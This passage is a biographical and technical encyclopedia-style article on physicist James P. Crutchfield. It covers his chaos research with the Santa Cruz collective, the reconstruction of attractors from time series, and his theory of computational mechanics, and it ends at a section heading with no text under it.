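# James P. Crutchfield: from the Santa Cruz chaos collective to the UC Davis Complexity Sciences Center

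## Student years and the Dynamical Systems Collective at Santa Cruz, to 1983

James P. Crutchfield, born in San Francisco on 30 June 1955, is an American physicist who studies how disorder and organisation arise together in natural systems. As a student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, he belonged to a small group that taught physicists to look for chaos in laboratory measurements, mainly through the 1980 paper "Geometry from a Time Series". He went on to found computational mechanics, a theory of how a process stores information about its past and uses it to produce its future. It is unrelated to the engineering field of the same name. He later worked at Berkeley, the Santa Fe Institute and the University of California, Davis, where he became director of the Complexity Sciences Center in 2007.

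### The basic ideas of chaos

A swinging pendulum's angle and speed completely describe its condition at any instant. Plotting one against the other makes every possible condition a point on a plane, which physicists call the pendulum's state space. As the pendulum swings, its point traces a path. With friction, the path spirals inward to the point that represents hanging straight down at rest. That point is an attractor, the region of state space in which a system's behaviour settles. A clock pendulum gets a small push on each swing, so its attractor is a closed loop.

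Prediction is easy in both cases because small errors in the starting point shrink or stay small. In other systems, errors grow. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. The rule involves no randomness, yet two starting values that differ by one millionth differ by two millionths after one step and four millionths after two. After about twenty steps, the difference is as large as the whole range. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only ten steps.

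This is chaos, unpredictable behaviour produced by fixed rules that amplify small differences. On a chaotic attractor (many papers say "strange attractor"), nearby paths separate exponentially while remaining inside a bounded region. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, the average rate of that separation. A positive λ means chaos, and a negative one means that errors die out. For the doubling rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

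Experimenters seldom measure the full state of a system. They usually have a time series, a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as the pendulum's angle read ten times a second.

### Early computing and education

Most of what is on record about Crutchfield's early training comes from his own account. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, Crutchfield (2017) traces it to his enthusiasm for mainframe computers in the 1960s and for information theory in the 1970s. He worked on magnetic bubble devices, a form of computer memory, for IBM at what later became its Almaden Research Center. He also worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) while its engineers were developing Ethernet, the graphical user interface and the personal workstation. He was an active member of the Homebrew Computer Club, a Silicon Valley hobbyists' group, and built a series of microcomputers.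 He suggested, and helped to program, a simulator of cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a fixed rule from their neighbours' values) on a prototype of what became the Apple I.

Crutchfield wrote this account about four decades later, in an article answering critics of his field, and gave few dates. A 1980 physics paper supports one part of the account, since it lists him at a Xerox PARC address.

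Crutchfield studied with two computing pioneers at Santa Cruz. David Huffman taught him discrete mathematics and information theory, drawing on his own 1950s work on minimal machines, which have the fewest internal states that can still produce a required behaviour. This idea reappeared in Crutchfield's later theory. Harry Huskey, who had been an engineer on the early American computers ENIAC and EDVAC, taught him computer architecture. The other half of his education was in statistical mechanics and dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time.

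According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Crutchfield earned a B.A. in physics and a B.A. in mathematics in 1979, and a Ph.D. in physics in 1983, all at Santa Cruz. His senior thesis, dated June 1979, was titled "Prediction and Stability in Classical Mechanics".

### The collective

Researchers at Santa Cruz were studying chaos before the Dynamical Systems Collective formed. Ralph Abraham, a mathematician there, describes this work in *Some elements for a history of the dynamical systems theory*, a collection of testimonies by Letellier, Abraham and colleagues (2021). In the early 1970s, he and his colleagues used a mainframe and a primitive graphics terminal to redraw chaotic attractors that others had found, including one published by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1963. Around 1978, by Abraham's recollection, a group of students, mainly Rob Shaw, Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and Crutchfield,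 started their own literature seminar and a programme of computer studies of chaos. They called themselves the Dynamical Systems Collective, and the journalist James Gleick's bestseller on chaos later made them famous as the Chaos Cabal.

Dates for the collective's start vary by a couple of years. The economist Barkley Rosser (2018) writes in *When Big Sur Met Silicon Valley* that Shaw arrived in 1975 and the others about two years later. Farmer and Packard had known each other since high school in New Mexico.

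Crutchfield was an undergraduate until June 1979, so he was the collective's junior member during its formative years and became a graduate student shortly before its best-known papers appeared. Rosser calls all four members graduate students, and UC Davis' *Collective Chaos Spawns a New Science* describes Crutchfield as a graduate student in the 1970s, which is true only of the last months of the decade.

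The members read the scattered literature together, simulated equations, watched the results on a screen and published jointly. Crutchfield's curriculum vitae lists four papers from 1980 and 1981 by all four members, sometimes with others such as Harold Froehling. Their subjects ranged widely, and Shaw and Crutchfield also co-authored a paper on a low-temperature experiment with helium films.

Their machines included an analog computer, in which voltages represent the variables and the wiring makes them obey the equations. The operator can turn a knob to change a setting and watch the picture of the attractor change. Ron Eglash, a scholar of science and technology, counts the Santa Cruz four among several groups whose discoveries about chaos came from analog systems, contrary to the common view that chaos theory was a direct product of digital computing. Crutchfield emphasizes the falling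 size and cost of computers in the late 1970s, which let researchers see and interact with solutions, whereas mathematicians had offered abstract proofs that solutions existed. The two explanations are compatible, since both involve a picture that researchers could interact with, and that was what mattered.

The group also had some influence beyond California. Otto Rössler, a German biochemist, devised one of the simplest sets of equations with a chaotic attractor in 1976. In testimonies that Letellier and colleagues collected, he recalls that the stimulation from Abraham and the "Santa-Cruz kids" was crucial to him, and he credits the four with naming the Rössler attractor.

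Their position at home was less secure. According to Rosser, the physics department did not really know how to handle them. He names as their protectors the physicist William Burke, who got them through their dissertations, and Abraham, their main intellectual mentor. Rosser was writing forty years later and gets Burke's first name wrong, so his account of the department needs some caution. Other physicists on campus clearly took an interest. UCSC Library's *Peter Scott, Professor of Physics* records that Scott took up chaotic systems, including dripping faucets, in the late 1970s. Two others in the department, Michael Nauenberg and Joseph Rudnick, wrote a paper with Crutchfield.

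Farmer and Packard also led members of the group in a project to predict roulette with concealed computers. Crutchfield helped build the machines, and Thomas Bass calls him the "hacker-in-residence" in *The Eudaemonic Pie* (1985), his book about the project. The method gave the players an edge in Las Vegas, but hardware trouble and casino security kept them from making much money.

By mid-1982 Farmer had left for Los Alamos, and the group was dispersing. In *Writing the History of Dynamical Systems and Chaos* (2002), the historians Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico describe chaos as a field that formed in the 1970s from mathematics, the study of disordered natural phenomena, and the computer. The collective benefited a good deal from being in one of the few places where a small group of students had access to all three.

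### Noise at the onset of chaos

Crutchfield wrote his first published research paper, on chaos in driven oscillators, with Bernardo Huberman of Xerox PARC in 1979. The next year they applied the idea to Josephson junctions, electronic devices made of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. Experimenters had reported a puzzling rise in noise in these devices. In *Noise Phenomena in Josephson Junctions* (1980), Huberman, Crutchfield and Packard pointed out that the junction follows the equation of a driven pendulum with friction and showed that this equation has chaotic solutions. They suggested that the "noise" could be the device's own deterministic motion.

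Crutchfield's more lasting contribution concerned genuine noise, the random jolts that heat and other outside disturbances give to every real system. The standard example is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

The setting r stays fixed during a run. For r between 1 and 3, the numbers settle on a single value. Just above 3 they alternate between two values, above about 3.449 they cycle through four, and then through eight, sixteen and so on. Each interval of r between these period doublings is shorter than the one before by a factor that approaches 4.669, a constant that the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered. Infinitely many doublings occur before r reaches about 3.56995, where chaos begins. Just above that point the numbers vary irregularly within many narrow bands, which merge in pairs as r rises.

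Experiments on fluids showed period doublings on the way to turbulence, but fewer than four, where the theory requires an infinite number. Crutchfield and Huberman (1980), in *Fluctuations and the Onset of Chaos*, offered an explanation. They added random kicks to a driven, damped oscillator and found that noise hides cycles beyond a certain period, along with the matching sets of many narrow bands, leaving a "bifurcation gap". Crutchfield, Farmer and Huberman (1982), in *Fluctuations and Simple Chaotic Dynamics*, analyzed this effect in the logistic map. With kicks of typical size 0.001, the four-value cycle is the longest that survives in the main sequence.

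In their account, a kick p at one step gives r x(1 − x) + p, which is exactly what the noiseless rule would have given at a slightly different setting, r + p/(x(1 − x)). A noisy system therefore behaves roughly like an average of noiseless systems over a range of nearby settings, which for the logistic map is about eight times as wide as the range of the kicks. Near the onset of chaos, the long cycles occupy tiny intervals of r, so even weak noise blends them with one another and with the chaotic bands just above. This blending also makes chaos begin at a lower r than in the noiseless case. Noise destroys cycles far more readily than it destroys chaos, because chaos already amplifies small disturbances.

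Crutchfield and colleagues located the setting at which λ first turns positive for noise levels spanning twelve orders of magnitude, and found that its shift follows a power law in the noise level, with exponent 0.82. Since the spacing between successive doublings shrinks by a factor of 4.669 each time, revealing one more doubling requires reducing the noise by a factor of 4.669 to the power 1/0.82, or about 6.6. Seeing three more requires noise nearly 300 times weaker, which largely explains why the fluid experiments stopped where they did.

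They also measured λ at the noiseless threshold, where it is zero without noise and grows as the noise level to the power 0.37. This exponent is consistent with the band merging, since each 6.6-fold increase in noise merges the bands in pairs and roughly doubles λ, and ln 2/ln 6.6 is 0.37. Crutchfield and his co-authors compared this with a magnet at its critical temperature, where an outside magnetic field produces order according to a power law. They called noise a "disordering field" because it plays the part of the magnetic field, with λ measuring disorder.

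These exponents came from computer runs, but *Scaling for External Noise at the Onset of Chaos* (Crutchfield, Nauenberg and Rudnick, 1981) calculated the noise exponent with Feigenbaum's renormalization method. The method applies the map twice and magnifies the region around its peak, which recovers a curve of the same shape. With noise present, each application adds a random kick. The second application also multiplies the first kick by the map's slope, and the magnification enlarges both kicks. Each repetition of the whole operation multiplies the noise by a fixed number. A later study, *On features of scaling in Duffing oscillator under action of impulses*, gives that number as 6.61903 and credits it to both Crutchfield's group and Boris Shraiman and colleagues. Shraiman's group had reached the scaling law by a different method, in a paper that the journal received eleven days after the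 Santa Cruz manuscript and printed immediately after it.

Díaz-Espinosa and de la Llave, in *Renormalization and Central Limit Theorem for Critical Dynamical Systems*, class both 1981 papers as heuristic rather than rigorous and supply their own mathematical theory for weak noise. Isaeva, Kuznetsov and Osbaldestin, in *The effect of noise on the dynamics of a complex map*, extended the method to systems whose periods triple, where the corresponding constant is about 12.2. Crutchfield later wrote in *Research Statement* that the noise work "completed Feigenbaum's phase transition picture of the routes to chaos". That seems fair for period doubling, but the plural "routes" is more generous, since these exponents belong to one route and the 1982 review gives only a few pages to another, in which regular motion breaks into irregular bursts.

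### The dissertation

Crutchfield's doctoral thesis, *Noisy Chaos* (August 1983), draws this work together. It separates two sources of unpredictability: the tangled paths of the chaotic system itself, and the information that leaks in from other systems coupled to it. Chaos amplifies this information until it affects the system's large-scale behaviour.

He used information theory to measure both sources. In related papers, he and Packard replaced each state with a symbol (for the logistic map, left or right of the peak, for example) and calculated how much new information each further symbol adds. A longer run of symbols keeps narrowing down the starting point if there is no noise, but noise stops the narrowing at a length that depends on the noise level.

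The thesis applies these measures to chaotic signals from two fluid experiments. It also describes work with an image-processing system whose patterns evolve in space as well as time. Crutchfield suggested there that dynamical systems theory, naively applied, might break down. He moved to Berkeley as a postdoctoral fellow the following month.

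## Finding chaos in measured data, 1980 to 1986

The fluid experiments in Crutchfield's thesis bore on an old dispute about turbulence. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had explained irregular flow as the sum of many independent oscillations, which start one after another as the fluid speeds up. In 1971 the physicist David Ruelle and the mathematician Floris Takens argued that such a combination was unlikely to occur in a real fluid. They suggested that a chaotic attractor might appear instead, after only a few oscillations had started.

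In Landau's picture, two independent oscillations produce a path through state space that winds around a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and each further oscillation adds a dimension to the torus. Landau's flow remains predictable in principle, however irregular it looks, because paths that start close together on a torus stay close together instead of separating as they do on a chaotic attractor.

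*Chaos* (Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues, 1986) describes an early attempt to decide between them. In 1974 Jerry Gollub and Harry Swinney put fluid in the gap between two nested cylinders and measured its velocity at one spot while they increased the rotation rate. The velocity was at first constant, then oscillated at one frequency, then at two. At a critical rotation rate, a continuous range of frequencies suddenly appeared, rather than the third, fourth and further frequencies that Landau's picture required.

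That result counted against Landau's theory, but it was only indirect evidence for a chaotic attractor, since plain noise also has a continuous range of frequencies. To see the attractor itself, an experimenter would have to plot the fluid's full state, which includes the velocity at every point in the gap, and Gollub and Swinney had measured the velocity at only one point.

### "Geometry from a Time Series"

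Packard, Crutchfield, Farmer and Shaw proposed a way round this in their 1980 paper. The variables of a system act on one another, so the history of any one of them contains information about the others. An experimenter can therefore take several quantities from a recording of one variable and use them as coordinates. One choice is the current reading and earlier ones spaced a fixed delay τ apart, such as x(t), x(t − τ) and x(t − 2τ). Another is the current reading and its first and second time derivatives.

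Suppose the reading is x(t) = cos t, which repeats every 2π. The reading is 0 at both t = π/2 and t = 3π/2, but the system is in different states, like a pendulum passing its lowest point in opposite directions. Pairing each reading with the one a quarter of a period earlier, cos(t − π/2) = sin t, gives points (cos t, sin t) that trace a circle. The two moments when the reading is 0 become (0, 1) and (0, −1), on opposite sides of the circle. Measuring one quantity is therefore enough to recover the closed loop that a plot of angle against speed would show.

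The paper's test system was the Rössler attractor, which comes from three equations in which a, b and c are fixed numbers:

dx/dt = −y − z

dy/dt = x + ay

dz/dt = b + z(x − c)

These equations show why one variable can be enough. If y is the recorded variable, the second equation gives x as dy/dt − ay. Substituting that into the first gives z as −d²y/dt² + a dy/dt − y. The whole state can therefore be calculated from y and its first two derivatives.

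The Santa Cruz group worked from a recording of x, where the algebra is less convenient, and did not use the equations to interpret it. They plotted x against its rate of change and compared the result with the true attractor plotted in x and y. Both pictures showed the same folded band. They conjectured that any three independent quantities that label the states uniquely and smoothly would give equivalent pictures, ones that smooth bending and stretching could turn into one another. The paper contained no proof, and Gershenfeld, in *Finding Hidden Meaning*, credits it with introducing the delay method as a hypothesis with an illustration.

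They also needed to tell how many coordinates an unfamiliar system requires. They collected all the moments at which the first coordinate had nearly the same value and looked at how widely the second varied among them. They then fixed the second as well and looked at the third. The number of coordinates they had to fix before the rest had sharply defined values was an estimate of the attractor's dimension. For the Rössler attractor, which is close to a thin folded sheet, that number is two.

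A similar plot can distinguish chaos from noise. Starting from 0.2, the logistic map at its most chaotic setting, x′ = 4x(1 − x), gives 0.64, 0.9216, 0.289, 0.822 and 0.585, and a longer list looks just as random. But the pairs (0.2, 0.64), (0.64, 0.9216) and (0.9216, 0.289) all lie on one parabola, and so does every later pair. If the numbers were independent noise, the pairs would scatter over an area. The ecologist Stephen Ellner makes the same point about a less chaotic setting of this map in *Chaos Meets Data in Population Ecology*. He quotes a colleague who asked in 1979 how anyone could ever distinguish such a series from a random one, and answers by plotting each value against the next.

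### How many delays are enough

Takens supplied a proof in 1981 in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence*. He considered a system whose states form a smooth, closed and bounded space of m dimensions, with a smooth rule of motion that can also run backwards. He showed that 2m + 1 successive readings of one smooth quantity are generically enough to distinguish every state from every other. The map from states to lists of readings is then an embedding, which preserves the shape of the space without tearing, creasing or gluing it.

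"Generically" means that exceptions exist but arbitrarily small changes to the rule or the measured quantity remove them. One exception is measuring only the third variable, z, in Lorenz's equations. The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so the left and right wings of the Lorenz attractor look the same in a recording of z. Takens also proved a version that uses the reading and its first 2m derivatives as coordinates. He included it only for completeness, but it is the one that applies to the Santa Cruz group's own picture.

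The number 2m + 1 comes from avoiding accidental crossings. A loop has one dimension, but on paper it can cross itself like a figure eight, and a small nudge only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a small nudge lifts one strand clear of the other. The cosine needed only two coordinates because its loop happens to be a circle.

Chaotic attractors are seldom smooth spaces with a whole number of dimensions. In 1991 Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli extended the theorem to these attractors using the box-counting dimension, d. A set has dimension d if covering it takes about ε⁻ᵈ boxes of side ε as ε shrinks. A line has d = 1 and a surface d = 2. Removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever, leaves the Cantor set, which has d = ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63.

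Their theorem requires more than 2d delay coordinates. Sauer (2006), in *Attractor Reconstruction I*, sketches the reason for the related case of n independent measurements. The attractor has about ε⁻²ᵈ pairs of boxes of size ε, and each pair has a chance of about εⁿ of landing on the same spot in the n-dimensional picture. The expected number of collisions is therefore about εⁿ⁻²ᵈ, which goes to zero as ε does if n is greater than 2d.

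This was a large practical gain, because d is the dimension of the attractor and m is the dimension of the space around it. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension slightly above 2, so five coordinates are enough. A fluid has an enormous state space, but if its motion settles on an attractor of low dimension, a modest number of delays can capture it. Takens had to assume that the fluid's motion settles onto a smooth finite-dimensional space before he could apply his theorem. Mathematicians later proved versions for infinite-dimensional systems with finite-dimensional attractors.

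The theorem also has conditions on cycles, and the cosine shows why. With a delay of one full period, each reading equals the delayed one, so the circle collapses to a line segment. The same happens with a delay of half a period, because the delayed reading is then the negative of the current one. Sauer shows that these two delays fail for any measured quantity, however many coordinates one adds. A delay of a third of a period avoids this problem.

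### Credit for the method

In the 1986 article, the four Santa Cruz authors described the method as "introduced by us and put on a firm mathematical foundation by Takens". Later specialists mostly agree. Pecora (2006) credits the 1980 paper as the first to address the problem of connecting a time series to the underlying state. Sauer's list of originators starts with the same paper, followed by three 1981 works by Takens, by Jean-Claude Roux and Swinney, and by Dirk Aeyels.

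Takens seems to have reached the idea on his own. He writes in his paper that he learned of other treatments of the problem only after finishing his research, and that he kept his own because it was somewhat more general. One of the works he cites there is a Santa Cruz preprint, which he dates May 1979, more than a year before its publication.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who later worked with Crutchfield, suggests a third candidate. In *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007), he agrees that the Santa Cruz paper was the first publication and Takens's the first proof, but a note in the 1980 paper makes him think the idea may have originated with Ruelle. If so, the group's own contribution was to develop the suggestion into a working method and show that it recovered a known attractor. That would still be substantial, since experimenters needed such a demonstration before they would trust the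 method with an unknown attractor.

### Noise and short records

The theorems assume exact readings, but real readings contain errors, and estimating derivatives magnifies them. If someone samples cos t every 0.01 units of time, with errors of up to 0.001 in each reading, a slope estimated from two neighbouring readings can be wrong by 0.2, though the true slope never exceeds 1. A second derivative estimated from three readings can be wrong by 40. Delayed readings carry only the original error of 0.001, which gives experimenters a good reason to prefer them.

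Using delays raises the problem of how long to make them. If τ is very short, the current and delayed readings are almost equal, so the points crowd along a diagonal line and noise hides the small differences between the readings. If τ is very long, chaos amplifies errors so much that the two readings are effectively unrelated. The theorems are little help in choosing a delay because they assume perfect data, for which almost any delay works.

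Noise also limits the detail visible in an attractor. It blurs each point into a small cloud, and at scales smaller than the cloud, the points spread in every available direction, whatever the attractor's true dimension.

Short recordings also limit which dimensions can be estimated reliably. If each axis is divided into ten intervals, a two-dimensional attractor occupies roughly 100 boxes and a five-dimensional one roughly 100,000. The rotating-cylinder recordings that Takens had in mind contained 8,192 readings, which is about 80 per box in two dimensions but only one for every twelve boxes in five. An estimate of a high dimension from so few points can easily come out too low, as can an estimate from noise with long-lasting correlations. As a check, Sauer recommends repeating the calculation on surrogate data, made by scrambling the recording in a way that keeps its simpler statistics.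 If the surrogate data give the same low dimension, the result is not evidence of chaos.

### The dripping faucet

The collective's best-known demonstration used a dripping faucet. Shaw did the experiment at Santa Cruz with Peter Scott, Stephen Pope and Philip Martein. In the first version, drops fell on a microphone and the experimenters timed the intervals between the sounds. At a low flow rate, the drops fall regularly. At a somewhat higher rate, they still fall separately, but in a pattern that never repeats.

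*Chaos* includes plots made from sets of 4,094 samples, with each interval plotted against the next two. Many of the plots have a horseshoe shape, which is characteristic of an attractor that stretches and then folds. The shape is a somewhat thickened version of the logistic map's parabola. Some of the plots closely resemble ones that the four authors made by adding simulated noise to variants of Hénon's rule, a simple equation with a chaotic attractor. At high flow rates the shapes were more complicated, and *Chaos* describes them only as "presumably" cross sections of attractors nobody had seen before.

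They argued that if vibrations or air currents had caused the irregularity, one interval would have no particular relation to the next, and the plot would be a featureless blob. They concluded that the presence of "any structure at all" showed that the randomness had a deterministic basis. But a process that depends on chance can also produce structure. If each interval were half the previous one plus a random amount, the plot would be a slanted cloud. The thinness of the horseshoe and its fold are better evidence, because simple noise with memory does not produce them. Even so, the match with Hénon's rule was only visual, and the researchers did not derive the rule from the physics of a hanging drop.

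### The rotating cylinders again

Once reconstruction was available, Swinney's group at the University of Texas returned to the rotating cylinders, and Farmer and Crutchfield joined the analysis. In *Low-Dimensional Chaos in a Hydrodynamic System*, Brandstater, Swift and colleagues (1983) estimated the flow's largest Lyapunov exponent, its metric entropy (the rate at which the motion produces new information) and the dimension of its attractor. Theiler's *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series* describes this dimension as the effective number of degrees of freedom.

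They found sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and a dimension below 5 for Reynolds numbers up to 30% above the onset of chaos. (The Reynolds number compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, and here it rises with the rotation rate.) All three quantities generally increased with the Reynolds number.

These numbers are more direct evidence against Landau's picture than the 1974 frequencies were. Motion on a torus has zero entropy and no positive Lyapunov exponents, however many oscillations it combines. Takens had allowed that such motion could persist over a real share of rotation rates, so theory could not exclude it and measurements were needed. The case for a specific chaotic attractor was weaker. For a dimension just under 5, ten delay coordinates would guarantee a faithful reconstruction, but nobody can inspect a ten-dimensional picture by eye.

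In 1986, Crutchfield and colleagues acknowledged that the images of the flow's attractor did not give the "striking demonstration" that the faucet did, and they based their case on the entropy and dimension. They claimed only that chaotic attractors described irregular motion near the transition, and said it was unclear whether a single attractor could usefully describe fully developed turbulence. They also declared Landau's theory disproved.

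By 2017 Crutchfield was no longer so cautious. He wrote that the chaotic-attractor hypothesis was "finally verified experimentally in 1983", and that this overthrew Landau's view of turbulence. The claim is reasonable for "weak" turbulence, to which he limits the subject elsewhere in the article. But the overthrow had started in 1974, when the third frequency failed to appear, and the 1983 result came from one type of apparatus in a narrow range just above the onset of chaos, so it does not establish the claim for turbulence in general.

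Another limit of reconstruction is that it recovers the shape of an attractor but not the equations that produce it. Crutchfield tried to extract those equations in 1987.

### Prediction and reductionism

*Chaos*, published in *Scientific American* in December 1986, mostly explains the subject to general readers, but it also argues for a view of what chaos means for science. It starts from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon de Laplace's claim that an intelligence that knew the present state of the universe exactly could calculate its whole future. *Chaos* gives two reasons why such prediction fails. Quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty about the present state unavoidable, and chaos amplifies that uncertainty. In the paper's example of idealised billiards, a player who ignored the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the galaxy would mispredict the cue ball's path after one minute.

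They also saw that short-term forecasts become possible if a simple chaotic attractor underlies data that scientists had set aside as random. Chaos also changes how researchers test a theory. Because they cannot use a long-range forecast as the test, they must compare the statistics and geometry of the attractor with those of the data.

This much is sound, but two of the supporting claims are not. The authors say that chaotic behaviour cannot have a closed-form solution, a formula that gives any future state directly, and that this is why no short cut to prediction exists. The logistic map at r = 4 is a counterexample. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Even with this formula, the precision of the measurement limits prediction, because each step doubles any error in θ.

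The second claim is that once the uncertainty has spread over the whole attractor, there is "simply no causal connection between past and future". This contradicts the authors' earlier statement that the past completely determines the future in principle. An observer can no longer infer the later state from a rough measurement of the earlier one, but the earlier state still causes the later one.

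Their argument about reductionism, the view that one can understand a system by taking it apart and studying each piece, has a similar weakness. They point out that a few simple components can interact to produce complicated behaviour, and that even a complete map of a nematode worm's nervous system is not enough to work out how the worm will behave. They add that large-scale behaviour cannot in general be deduced from knowledge of the individual components. Yet Lorenz found his attractor by computing it from three equations, and the Santa Cruz group explored others in the same way. In those cases the parts and their interactions were enough, provided that someone ran the whole system forward. The worm differs because a wiring map leaves out how strongly each connection acts. Chaos is a good reason to study whole systems as well as their parts, but it does not show that the parts and their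 interactions leave something out.

### Free will

Near the end, the authors suggest that creativity may depend on a chaotic process that selectively amplifies small fluctuations into the large-scale mental states people experience as thoughts. Some of those thoughts are decisions, and in this way, they write, "chaos provides a mechanism that allows for free will" in a world of deterministic laws.

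Amplifying small fluctuations does not give a person control over a decision, whether the fluctuations are determined or random. A dripping faucet also amplifies small fluctuations, and it makes no decisions. If earlier events fix the fluctuations, as deterministic laws require, they also fix the decision, and amplification only makes the causes harder to trace. If the fluctuations are truly random, as quantum events may be, the decision depends on something the person did not choose and could not control.

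The best defence of the claim rests on the word "selectively". A brain might generate many possibilities from small fluctuations and then keep those that suit the person's aims. Many philosophers hold that a choice is free if it comes from the person's own reasons, even in a deterministic world. On that view, the freedom lies in the selection. Chaos is only one possible source of options, and a person whose good judgment made every choice easy to predict would be just as free.

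Chaos weakens one argument against free will, that someone with enough data could forecast a person's every decision. If thinking is chaotic, no feasible measurement would allow such forecasts for long. Unpredictability can also be useful, and the 1986 article "Chaos" gives the example of prey that escapes a predator by turning erratically. But a hare that dodges at random has no more control over which way it turns than one that always dodges left, so unpredictability alone does not amount to free will.

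## Computational mechanics at Berkeley, and the dispute over who came first

Crutchfield spent fourteen years in Berkeley's physics department. His curriculum vitae lists fellowships from the Miller Institute (September 1983 to September 1985) and IBM (October 1985 to September 1986), then a post as research physicist from October 1986 to August 1997.

Attractor reconstruction had given Crutchfield the shape of a system's behaviour but not the rule behind it. He and his Berkeley colleague Bruce McNamara tried to recover that rule from data. *Equations of Motion from a Data Series* (Crutchfield and McNamara, 1987) described a search through a space of possible equations, using an information measure to choose the best model. Their method could also estimate the noise level, the Lyapunov exponents and the number of coordinates the system needs.

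Anyone who uses such a method must first choose a family of formulas. A formula in x and x² exactly fits data from the logistic map, but no polynomial can exactly fit data from the rule that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, because that rule's graph has a jump in the middle. By Crutchfield's later account, the method worked well when the chosen family matched the system, but otherwise it "failed miserably" and gave no clue about which family would work better.

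Crutchfield wanted a description that did not depend on the scientist's first guess, and he looked for it in automata theory, the study of abstract machines that read or write symbols. In the 1950s and 1960s, theorists had ranked these machines by their memory, from a fixed number of internal states to unlimited storage on stacks and tapes. Crutchfield and Karl Young applied the idea to chaotic systems in a four-page 1989 paper, "Inferring Statistical Complexity".

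### Causal states and the ε-machine

Suppose an observer has watched a process emit symbols for a very long time and wants to forecast what comes next. Most details of the past make no difference to the forecast. Crutchfield and Young proposed to ignore those details by grouping pasts that predict the same future. Two pasts, p and p′, belong together when, for every possible future,

Pr(future | p) = Pr(future | p′)

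Each group is a causal state. When the process emits another symbol, the past grows and may fall into a different group. The current causal state and the new symbol determine the next state, a property called unifilarity. The ε-machine consists of the causal states and the transition probabilities Tᵢⱼ(s), where Tᵢⱼ(s) is the chance that a process in state i emits symbol s and moves to state j.

Shalizi and Crutchfield explain in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that they use causality only in a very weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. A causal state summarises what the past implies about the future, but it need not correspond to anything an experimenter could change.

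The theory's three main quantities all use Shannon's entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about something that takes the value x with probability p(x):

H[X] = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy rate, h, is the average unpredictability of the next symbol once the whole past is known. It equals the entropy of a block of L symbols divided by L, as L grows without limit:

h = lim H[L symbols] / L

The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states, where pᵢ is the probability of finding the process in state i:

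C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The excess entropy, E, is the information that the past shares with the future, again as a limit over longer and longer blocks:

E = H[future] − H[future | past]

### A worked example

A simple example is a process that never emits two 0s in a row and, after a 1, emits 0 or 1 with equal chance. Only the last symbol affects the forecast, so there are two causal states: A, for pasts that end in 1, and B, for pasts that end in 0. From A, the process either emits 1 and stays in A or emits 0 and moves to B. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A.

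The process enters B only from A, and only half the time, so B is half as probable as A. Their probabilities are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, which gives

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits

The next symbol is a fair coin toss in A (one bit) and certain in B (zero bits), so h = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits. When the last symbol contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future, the excess entropy is the entropy of a single symbol minus h, which here is 0.9183 − 0.6667, or 0.252 bits.

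The process thus stores 0.918 bits, but its past shares only 0.252 bits with its future. The difference is the average uncertainty that remains when someone infers the current state from the symbols that follow. If the next symbol is 0, the state must have been A. If it is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols do not help because the process is now in A either way. The average uncertainty is therefore two thirds of one bit, or 0.667 bits.

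| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No two 0s in a row | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Strict alternation (0101…) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin has no complexity on this measure, because every past sequence of tosses gives the same forecast. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is perfectly predictable but has one bit of complexity, because predicting the next result requires knowing the last one. An older measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces a sequence, and it is highest for random sequences. Crutchfield and Young measured structure instead and treated randomness as a separate quantity.

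### Optimality and uniqueness

The 1989 paper did not fully prove that causal states are the best choice. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved it ten years later by comparing causal states with every other way of grouping pasts.

They proved that no grouping forecasts better than the causal states, because these keep every difference between pasts that affects the future. They also proved that no equally accurate grouping has a lower complexity. Combining pasts from two causal states would mix two different forecasts and lose accuracy, so an equally accurate grouping can differ from the causal states only by splitting them. In the worked example, grouping pasts by their last two symbols gives three groups (01, 11 and 10), each with probability 1/3. This raises the memory to 1.585 bits without improving the forecasts. Finally, they proved that any grouping as accurate and as simple as the causal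 states is the same grouping under other labels, apart from pasts that have zero probability.

The proofs assume that the symbols and time steps are discrete, that the statistics do not change over time and that the observer knows all the probabilities exactly. They also assume that the observer is predicting the whole future. An observer who predicts only the next few symbols can sometimes use fewer states.

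A further limit is that all the rivals are groupings of observed pasts. The physicist Peter Grassberger, of the Jülich research centre in Germany, discusses an example in *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2018). A device reads a hidden series of fair tosses with outcomes A and B, and writes 0 whenever an A follows a B, and 1 otherwise. The device needs to remember only the last toss, which is one bit. An observer who sees only the 0s and 1s has to count the 1s since the last 0, because after k of them the chance that the next symbol is 0 is k/(2k + 2). Every count gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many causal states, with a statistical complexity of 2.71 bits.

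The ε-machine is the smallest predictor that an observer can build from past data, but a smaller mechanism may have produced that data. This weakens Crutchfield's claim that a system's architecture "lies in its causal states".

### Grassberger's claim to priority

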